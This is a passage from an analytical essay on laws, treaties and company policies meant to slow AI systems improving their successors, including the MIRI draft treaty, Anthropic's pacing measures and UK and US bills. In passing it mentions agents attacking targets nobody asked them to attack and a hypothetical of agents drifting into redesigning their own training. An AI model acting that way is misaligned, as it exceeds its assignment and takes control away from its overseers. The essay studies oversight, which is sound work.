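The company could then test the disputed findings on small models. If most of those the engineers had rejected worked, the human step would be slowing progress, perhaps for good safety reasons. If most failed, the engineers would be saving the company from wasted training runs, and an AI acting alone would have progressed more slowly. To compare research direction separately, the assistant could draw up a research plan every few months without seeing the one people had written, and the company could check how far the two diverged.

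Results from one company wouldn't settle the claim about the process as a whole. If engineers refuse a finding because it looks dangerous, and a rival discovers and applies it a month later, the refusal has only delayed its use by a month. The claim would be seriously weakened only if effective findings that one company refused as unsafe regularly stayed out of everyone else's models too.

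## The case for limiting the research or the use of AI in it

If it makes no difference whether a person or an AI starts a training run, restricting who may start one does not limit the research that makes each successor better. A law against AI systems training other AI systems would not have affected Google's tiling rule, which a search using frozen models found and engineers put into use. People who draw this conclusion want to intervene earlier. Some would limit the research itself, whether people or AI do it. Others would limit only the use of the strongest AI models in research, leaving people free to make the same discoveries at their own speed.

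### Article VIII of the MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal for limiting research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every kind of thinking, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

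The treaty would mainly limit the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

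Better training methods would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single discovery can have the same effect much sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at that rate.

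Article VIII of the treaty therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- methods for training a model outside monitored facilities, on scattered computers, or in ways designed to evade the size limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
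- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Under the treaty, a Research Controls division with a representative from each member country would class every restricted activity as either Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent Banned research, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division could change which activities fell into each class, and the definition of restricted research itself, as the field developed. A researcher could therefore learn from the treaty which topics were restricted, but not which of them were banned.

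The definitions depend on what the research would make possible, regardless of who did it. A finding by a frozen AI assistant would fall under the same restrictions as a person's. An engineer who applied a banned method would not be exempt just because no AI had trained anything.

Scher and colleagues compare this to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The courts have never settled whether this "born secret" doctrine violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

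Under a companion article, each country would also set up a secure way to report and contain restricted discoveries that people make by accident. This could matter a great deal when people use AI assistants. Someone might ask one to speed up a program for analysing medical scans and get a faster calculation that also speeds up the training of general-purpose models.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for such a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's website, better algorithms are "just as deadly as better hardware". If people could train powerful AI on ordinary consumer computers, governments would need very intrusive measures to prevent it, and those measures would fail sooner. Nobody can recall a published method the way inspectors can find a chip and switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can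 stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. They guess that a ban on publishing new ones would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies.

### What the draft leaves open

The first category depends largely on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Google's tiling rule cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is neither significant nor dramatic. But a hundred separate savings of 1% would together cut it by 63%, and all of them might be allowed under this division if each were judged alone.

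*Article VIII*, the version on the book's website, avoids this problem by covering any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models (the most capable ones) that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop or use. It would cover the tiling rule, but also a lot more ordinary work. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues explicitly permit research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but *Article VIII* does not.

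The drafters don't regard either wording as final. Scher and colleagues say that banning broad categories of research is a challenge when private companies already have the know-how. In an online discussion of the treaty, one drafter admitted that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII. A reader had suggested several tests, such as banning any system that still works well when copied into a different field. That test would ban general-purpose AI, but it might also ban a good statistical method.

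How much the restrictions would harm ordinary science depends on which research they cover. Scher and colleagues describe restricting research as "normally a bad idea". They hope for negligible damage outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. Some safety research would probably be restricted too, because it uses the same methods as capability research.

The permission for specific applications gives scientists only limited protection, because they also rely on general-purpose models. AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries, for example, depended on Gemini. Under the treaty, scientists could keep using the existing Gemini but could not expect a much better one. The limits on chip manufacturing could also affect other industries, because some of the same processes produce other kinds of chips. People who had worked on restricted topics might have to give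 interviews to American and Chinese officials, and the authorities could monitor where they worked.

Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Tracking researchers works less well once AI does much of the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether somebody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. As of August 2025, they thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, and they wanted the halt to begin before that changed.

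That condition may no longer hold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was becoming more able to build the next generation. If he is right, a treaty signed now would have to control what people ask existing models to do as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues expected such controls to be more invasive.

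Under the treaty, inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs it permits use only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence of banned research. This would make it hard to use a finding secretly obtained from an AI assistant in any run that inspectors could see. So even a treaty that restricts the research itself relies partly on a check when people apply the findings.

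### Anthropic's limits on Fable 5

Anthropic tried a narrower approach when it released Claude Fable 5, its strongest public model, on 9 June 2026. It restricted what customers could do with the model. Willison (2026) quotes a passage on this from the model's system card, a document that describes its safety tests and safeguards. In the passage, Anthropic said it had made Fable less effective at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples were systems for pretraining (the first and largest phase of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development.

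When the safeguards detected such a request, they would weaken Fable's answer without the user's knowledge, by altering its instructions or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Critics objected to the policy within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert of Interconnects called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly.

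Anthropic apologised a day after the release and made the safeguards visible, but it kept the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, its previous model. An outside engineer could therefore still get help with a pretraining system, but from a weaker model. Anthropic said it had first hidden the safeguards because users can probe visible ones for gaps, and that it could aim hidden ones more narrowly, with very few false positives.

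False positives are a serious problem because frontier development has no clear boundary. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes training search and ranking models for a small travel app. Ready fine-tunes models of a type that was a frontier research project five years earlier. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the same complaint about safety research, much of which it describes as hard to separate from frontier development. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hamper people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic had to face in practice the question of where to draw the line, which MIRI's drafters left to a future committee.

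The limits could slow outsiders but did not restrict Anthropic's own use of the model. If Anthropic was ahead, the limits exempted the company most able to advance the frontier.

### Howard's reversal

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, made that objection on 10 June and proposed the reverse. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work but should let all other researchers use it. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still "by definition" and that no company would gain a dangerous amount of power over the rest.

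Howard said in the same thread that he does not himself want to slow recursive self-improvement and would prefer to open it up to as many people as possible. He argued that, to be consistent, a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should make sure its own staff can't use that model for recursive self-improvement.

His "by definition" is too strong. The leader could still do research with people and weaker models. Its rivals could also overtake it with help from the best model available. The new leader would then have to stop using its own best model, and the old leader would no longer be restricted, so the frontier would move each time the lead changed.

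The rule would slow progress more if the best model were far ahead of the second best, because the leader would lose a valuable research tool. If the gap were small, the leader could switch to the second-best model and lose very little. A company might also keep its best model private so that it never appeared in a public ranking. The rule would do more to spread power among companies than to slow them all down, which fits Howard's preference.

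### Amodei's speed limit

Howard complained that Anthropic restrained other people and not itself. Five months later, the company accepted a small restraint on its own research. Amodei had already argued in September that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He cited the acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose stopping training or technical progress.

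In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, Amodei's name for the strict sense of the term. He contrasts this with the help that AI models have given for years, such as more efficient mathematical operations and code for filtering data, and wants to draw a line somewhere between the two.

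He suggests a waiting period after each major advance, and Lifland (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. During that period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

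Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic itself will try out a 14-day version of the wait and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's passage on the delay, which gives the dates as November to January. The delay is mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

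| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed legal speed limit | Use of a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, for 60 to 90 days at first | Capability research by people and older models; training runs; safety research with the new model |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The same use of each new Anthropic model that advances the frontier, for 14 days after its training | The same activities, at Anthropic |
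| Anthropic's training delay | The pretraining of one model, for at least six weeks | Research and development, including capability research with existing models |

None of these measures requires a person to read a finding before the company applies it. The waiting periods give people time to test a new model before the company uses it for research. After that, the model can produce findings at any speed, with no more review than before.

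The legal version also depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". A company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step was large enough to start the legal time period. Anthropic's wording, which covers each model that "advances the frontier", makes that argument harder, but Anthropic decides for itself when a model qualifies.

The search for better training methods is part of Anthropic's business plan. Willison transcribed a video that the company made for investors before its stock-market launch in November 2026, in which co-founder Tom Brown explains "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company get more from the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have needed 100 units of compute needs only 25. Brown expects Claude to find such multipliers "entirely by itself" one day, and their number to grow at an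 accelerating rate. A 14-day wait would keep each new Claude out of that search for two weeks, while the previous one continued it.

### How much time these measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has built a mathematical model of it. The model's median estimate is that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5–7% of a six-week delay. Eli Lifland, who works at the group, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

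The estimate is so small because research and development continue during the delay. Staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. The chips reserved for that run can also be used for other work in the meantime. In the discussion under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether the delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and could spend the time on the later phases of their training. Another replied that if such a public statement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

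Lifland expects the waiting periods to delay progress more, because they hold back the research itself. Keeping Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. For the longer wait, Lifland makes the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland stresses that all these medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

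The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic will train six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. If each generation is delayed by 14 days, the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. Häggström also assumes that nothing else advances during the delays. He calls these assumptions optimistic, since six generations may be far too many.

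Häggström's 84 days is better read as an upper limit than a forecast. During each wait Anthropic still has the previous Claude, so it loses only the extra help that the new one would have given. This may be why Lifland's model gives a delay of two to four weeks for the same policy, although its milestones differ from Häggström's point of no return. By either estimate, the 14-day wait adds weeks or a few months, which is less than the extra year or two that Amodei had written in September could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

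### Why Amodei starts small

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Competition limits how long one company can wait on its own. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only Anthropic waited 90 days, it could lose much of its lead over OpenAI or Google. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate instead, but some ways of doing so are legally difficult without government support.

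Delaying a model by six weeks can matter a great deal to Anthropic and make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The company loses sales and perhaps its place in the market, while research that continues in the meantime keeps the wider process moving. The size of the company's loss is therefore a poor measure of how much the delay slows recursive improvement.

Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to adopt it. He says he asks recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. By this reasoning, a 14-day wait is worth trying even if it achieves little directly, because the company can then show regulators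 and rivals how it works. Lifland agrees that practising the technique has some value.

The strategy has a drawback, which Amodei acknowledges. It works best for a company that is ahead, and being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible. He thinks the gain in responsibility does not make up for the added competition, because he considers Anthropic's best practices still far from adequate.

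Amodei would like every company to adopt the longer wait of 60 to 90 days, but has not committed Anthropic to doing so while its rivals don't. Häggström objects to this condition because he thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The disagreement is partly about facts. A long wait by Anthropic alone might give the lead to someone more reckless if Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, but its falling behind would not reduce safety if it is no safer than they are.

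Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one, possibly based on the MIRI treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a temporary, compulsory pause on improving frontier capabilities as the simplest first option for the US government. The pause would cover the models that companies use internally as well as those they sell. Unlike a waiting period, it would also stop older models from continuing the work, and it would apply equally to improvements that engineers think of themselves.

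## How draft bans treat a person who approves or applies AI research

A ban on AI doing the research needs a special rule for an engineer who uses an AI's idea, because the ban's wording decides whether the engineer's approval takes the work outside it. A pause on all frontier research needs no such rule, and neither does a treaty like MIRI's, which restricts a method regardless of who discovers it. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills about two weeks apart to restrict automated AI research, and the bills treat the engineer very differently.

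### The UK bill

The British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The group drafted it in May 2026 with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, brought it to the House of Commons on 8 September. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a ten minute rule motion, in which an MP makes a short speech asking for leave to introduce a bill.

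Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support it but is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely pass. The bill may also differ from the May draft. Out-Law quotes its definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft except that "capability" was plural in May. This is little evidence that the clauses on research also match, and the analysis of those clauses applies to Sobel's bill only if they are unchanged.

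The draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because it can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services. It also restricts three kinds of precursor:

- **Resources**, chiefly computing power.
- **Skills**, meaning an AI's ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technology such as weapons.
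- **Accelerants**, meaning scientific goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible.

The Home Secretary would have to issue regulations that list automated AI research as an accelerant. After that, anyone who intentionally pursued it could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

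### What "material autonomy" means

Section 6 defines automated AI research as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". Its examples cover nearly the whole research cycle: choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, producing training data, building reward mechanisms, running experiments from start to finish and designing chips.

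Under ControlAI's definition, an AI system acts with material autonomy only if both of these are true:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
- No natural person specified or approved them before each material stage of direction or design.

An AI's influence is usually easy to show. AlphaEvolve, for example, clearly influenced the design of the kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. Most cases would therefore depend on human approval. If a person approves each stage beforehand, the work does not count as automated AI research, however much of it the AI did.

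The draft does not define approval. Its section on skills has a much stricter test of human involvement. Under that test, an AI can have a skill "independently" even when people take part, if their part is "nominal or perfunctory", if they only provide resources, access or "execution at the direction of the system", or if they otherwise lack meaningful control. An engineer who starts a training run because an assistant recommended it, without judging the recommendation, fits that description well. But the test applies only "for the purposes of this section", and the section on accelerants has no equivalent.

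A court might infer from the difference that Parliament deliberately required less for research. Or it might hold that nobody can approve something without knowing roughly what it is, so signing something unread doesn't count as approval. British courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal offence in the defendant's favour, so the second, more lenient reading is a serious possibility.

Parliament could close the gap by copying the strict test into section 6. The Home Secretary could also add AI research to the list of skills, with the consent of both Houses. The strict test would then apply, but the law would restrict improvements in an AI's ability to do research instead of research that an AI does without approval.

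ControlAI's draft requires approval before a stage of research begins, but does not require anyone to read the result before it changes a model's weights. If a manager approves a plan for an AI to search for faster kernels, test them and install any that is faster than the current one, the AI could put its own finding into the next training run without anyone reviewing it. A prosecutor might reply that each new kernel is a new design and needs its own approval, but the draft does not define "material stage".

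A frozen assistant could fall under the ban, because the definition does not depend on whether the assistant is frozen. If a company let one spend months choosing its own hypotheses and designing experiments, and nobody approved its agenda, the assistant could be acting with material autonomy even though it never trained a model.

Some of the wording is unfinished. The definition of material autonomy refers to research described in "subsection (3)", which is the definition itself. The intended reference must be subsection (2), and a court would probably read it that way.

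### Three cases under the draft

Three invented cases show how much depends on approval.

**One idea from a chat.** A researcher asks a frozen assistant why a small model loses track of long documents. The assistant suggests presenting the training data in a different order. She tests the idea, finds that it works and uses it to train the company's next model. The ban on automated research does not apply. Although the AI influenced her method, she set the question and chose the method before she tested it, and a single suggestion is hardly research "to a substantial extent". The ban would still not apply if a thousand of her colleagues did the same every day and each approved what they used, even though the AI's total contribution could then be very large.

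At another company, AI agents draw up the research agenda, choose the experiments, write the code and recommend what should go into the next model. A manager receives a summary before each stage and signs it. On a literal reading, the company is not doing automated AI research, even if the manager spends ten seconds on each summary and has never refused to sign one. If a court required the manager to exercise real judgement, the same conduct could bring a life sentence. A careful company would probably want records showing that its managers sometimes sent plans back. Whether those records reflected any understanding of the plans would depend on how well people can judge AI research.

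**A pipeline that nobody approves.** A third company lets its agents choose their own topics, train and test new models, and use the best one as the next researcher. This is automated AI research under ControlAI's definition, and the people who intentionally set it up commit an offence. A single approval at the start would not protect them, because each material stage needs its own. The result is less clear if the company assigned the agents other work and they drifted into redesigning their own training. The offence requires intent, so the company might not commit it until somebody noticed and let the work continue. The draft also provides for a scheme that would let people report accidents without fear of being charged.

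A company whose manager approves everything could produce the same successor model nearly as fast as a company with no approval step. The ban would slow the research only if approval took significant time or led to actual refusals, and the draft requires neither.

### What the general offence still covers

Section 7 applies whether a person or an AI does the research. Under it, intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development is an offence, and so is engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Work designed to produce a material improvement in one of the listed skills counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence. If the researcher had reordered her training data to make the model better at breaking into computers without help, she could be guilty regardless of where the idea came from.

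ControlAI's draft rules out three defences to the intentional offence: that the work was meant to do good, that it followed a voluntary safety code, and that it was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". If a company that builds security software for hospitals had one team training a model to break into networks without human help, it could not defend that team's work by pointing to its work for hospitals. The prosecution would still have to prove what the activity was designed to do, so an engineer who improved a medical model and accidentally made it better at hacking would not be guilty of the intentional offence.

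That engineer might still be reckless. Recklessness requires a substantial risk that the activity could lead to superintelligence, and that the person either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. The draft presumes the risk to be substantial whenever the work is materially connected with a material improvement in a listed skill. This could cover much ordinary capability research, because a better way to train a general-purpose model is likely to make it better at programming, and therefore at hacking. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions against such "transferable gains". Ignoring a relevant precaution would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

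The list of excluded defences doesn't apply to recklessness, so a court could still consider the purpose of the research when deciding whether someone was reckless. It might think it reasonable to run a small risk for a valuable medical result.

A manager who approves research without reading the summaries could be liable under this offence. The manager's approvals keep the work outside the ban on automated research, but if the next model is much better at hacking, the unread summaries are evidence that nobody gave the risk due consideration. The draft also treats anyone partly responsible for a company's offence as having committed it themselves. When a court decides who directed work in the United Kingdom, it may look at who approved the funding, the project or the technical objectives. A manager would therefore have a strong personal reason to read the summaries, although the draft does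 not directly require it.

This supports the argument that a human step keeps someone accountable. It gives less support to the argument that the step slows research, because a manager can read a plan carefully, find no warning signs and approve it the same afternoon.

### The Beijing red line

An earlier proposal would require human assistance as well as approval. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. Their statement, whose signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed several red lines that no AI system should cross. One is that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and ...". This red line also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to successors as well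 as to an AI that edits its own weights.

The researcher who takes one idea from a chat clearly meets this standard, since she both approves the change and does the work. It is less clear whether the company with the signing manager does. The manager explicitly approves each stage, but if the agents do everything else, it is hard to identify any human assistance. Starting the training run might count, since the statement doesn't define assistance, but if pressing a button is enough, requiring assistance adds little to requiring approval.

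The words "be able to" also make the Beijing statement stricter than the British draft. A company that asks for approval every time would still violate it if its agents had the access and skill to proceed without approval. Keeping an assistant frozen, with no power to start a training run, is a direct way to comply, so the statement comes closest of the texts compared here to a rule favouring frozen assistants. But it doesn't limit how many of the assistants' findings people may apply, or how quickly. It is a statement of principle, with no inspectors or penalties.

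### The rule in *A Narrow Path*

ControlAI's earlier thinking was stricter on the engineer. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors published in October 2024, includes a rule against AIs improving AIs. The rule relies on the idea of a "found system", a program that developers obtained through mathematical optimisation instead of writing it by hand. Every large language model is a found system because training sets its weights, but an ordinary compiler is not, since programmers wrote its instructions.

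This definition depends on the kind of tool that produced a finding, regardless of who approves it. That avoids the problem of people approving findings they haven't read, but it also treats identical findings differently. For example, engineers could use a better tiling rule if a hand-written search program found it, but the ban might apply if Gemini found the same rule.

The main objection to the rule is that it is either too strict or too weak. If it forbids any use of a found system in AI development, companies lose their coding assistants, the classifiers that filter their training data and the models that grade answers during training. They might also have to discard good ideas because somebody first discussed them with a chatbot. If the rule forbids only direct changes by one AI to another, a company can have the AI describe the change and an engineer type it in, which adds a few minutes'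 work and produces the same successor.

A rule between these extremes could allow advice from AI but ban its most direct contributions, such as training data that one model writes for the next, reward scores, and code that goes into use unedited. Inspectors could look for those contributions in a company's records. Advice is much harder to trace, because a finished training method doesn't show whether an engineer or an AI assistant thought of it.

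The objection is strong, but a ban would slow recursive improvement only if it made companies lose time. A ban on coding assistants would slow research because those assistants save so much time, and a strict ban would burden companies and delay research more as AI does more of the work. ControlAI's 2026 draft lets approved research continue, which greatly reduces the burden but also removes most of the delay.

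### The Sanders-Casar bill

The American bill restricts what an AI system can do, so a person's approval makes little difference. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar outlined it in early September and introduced the full version on 23 September. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

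Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition included systems that somebody could easily modify to reach the human level. The summary did not mention AI research or the people who apply it. The definition in the later text is somewhat stricter. A system would have to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

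The more important addition for research is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the ban covers use inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the first characteristic as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that another is a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

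A frozen assistant may well be capable of greatly accelerating research. If so, all three invented companies would be breaking the law by having it, including the one whose researcher used a single idea. This would be true even if a person had read every finding, or if nobody had used the assistant for research. The same researcher could freely use the same idea if it came from a weaker assistant that lacked the forbidden characteristics.

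The wording that Reason quotes restricts systems and does not mention findings that people apply. A finding can outlast the system that produced it. A company might use a powerful model to produce a thousand improvements, delete the model and give the list to its engineers. It would have broken the law by possessing the model, but the quoted ban would not stop the engineers from using the list. Other parts of the bill might stop them. Stan reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules, and that companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems. But findings that made training more efficient would help companies build stronger models below that limit.

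The bill gives government officials a power of approval. Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit their plans to the department before development and obtain its final approval before releasing a model to the public. Unlike a manager whose company is racing its competitors, an official has no commercial reason to approve a model. But the official would be judging a whole model, and might never consider the many findings that went into it.

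How much the bill would ban depends on what "capacity" means. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. That would slow recursive improvement far more than any approval rule, but it would also end every other use of those models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, though a general-purpose model that can help with medicine may also be able to help with AI research. The alternative wording, "greatly accelerate", is easier to satisfy than "automate", even if the bill's supporters could argue that a model has the capacity to automate research only if it can do nearly all of the work. The doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR estimated might satisfy the alternative wording.

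Casar has since proposed a narrower ban. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject might win Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A separate bill would need a definition, and its drafters would have to decide whether it covers a model that only advises engineers.

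## How much time a human step adds to the research cycle

If the law requires people to approve AI research, they slow it down by the time they take and by the useful findings they turn down. The time is easier to estimate. Suppose the stages of the research cycle follow one another, so that

cycle time = research time + human decision time + training time

Research time runs from the first idea to a tested finding, including experiments. Human decision time is the time people need to read, select and approve findings, plus any time they spend implementing the findings themselves. Training time runs from the start of the successor's training to the finished model.

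A hypothetical company spends 120 days on research, 20 on human decisions and 40 on training, so its cycle takes 180 days. If AI assistants make research ten times faster, research takes 12 days and the whole cycle takes 72, while a rival that skips the human step needs only 52. If research becomes a hundred times faster, the two cycles take 61.2 and 41.2 days.

| Speed of research | Cycle with human step | Cycle without it | Human share of the cycle | Training share of the cycle |
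|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 days | 160 days | 11% | 22% |
| 10 times faster | 72 days | 52 days | 28% | 56% |
| 100 times faster | 61.2 days | 41.2 days | 33% | 65% |

The human step takes 20 days in every row, but it lengthens the cycle by a larger percentage as research speeds up. It makes the cycle 12.5% longer at the original research speed and 49% longer at a hundred times that speed. Training remains the larger limit because it takes 40 days. Even if research took no time, training and the human step would make the cycle 60 days long. Halving the training run would save the company as much time as removing the human step.

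### Amdahl's law

Computer designers know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, the computer architect who made the argument in 1967. A computer with many processors can split only part of a program's work among them, and the rest takes as long as before.

Suppose a process takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share f of it faster by a factor of s. That share now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The overall speed-up, S, is the old time divided by the new time:

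S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the example, research takes 120 of the 180 days, so f is 2/3. With s = 10, S is 1 / (1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5, which cuts the cycle from 180 days to 72. As s grows, f/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 3 here. Without the human step, research takes 120 of 160 days, so f is 3/4 and the limit of S is 4.

The formula assumes that the other stages take as long as before and that the amount of work is fixed, but companies can change both.

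### Shorter training runs

Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow AI progress once AI did all the research. On its middle estimate, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before software progress became twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, a company would also have to halve its training time, which it could do by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a more capable one in the same time. Retraining would therefore make the acceleration take about 20% longer without stopping it.

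Training runs slow progress more if AI takes over research before companies have shortened them. In Forethought's simple simulation of that case, the first run lasted 100 days, and runaway growth took about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. When the first run lasted 30 days, retraining roughly doubled the time.

A better algorithm doesn't shorten human decisions in the same way. The company can shorten them by hiring more reviewers, giving them better tools or letting them look less closely. If it does none of these and its training runs fall below 20 days, the human step will limit the research cycle more than training does.

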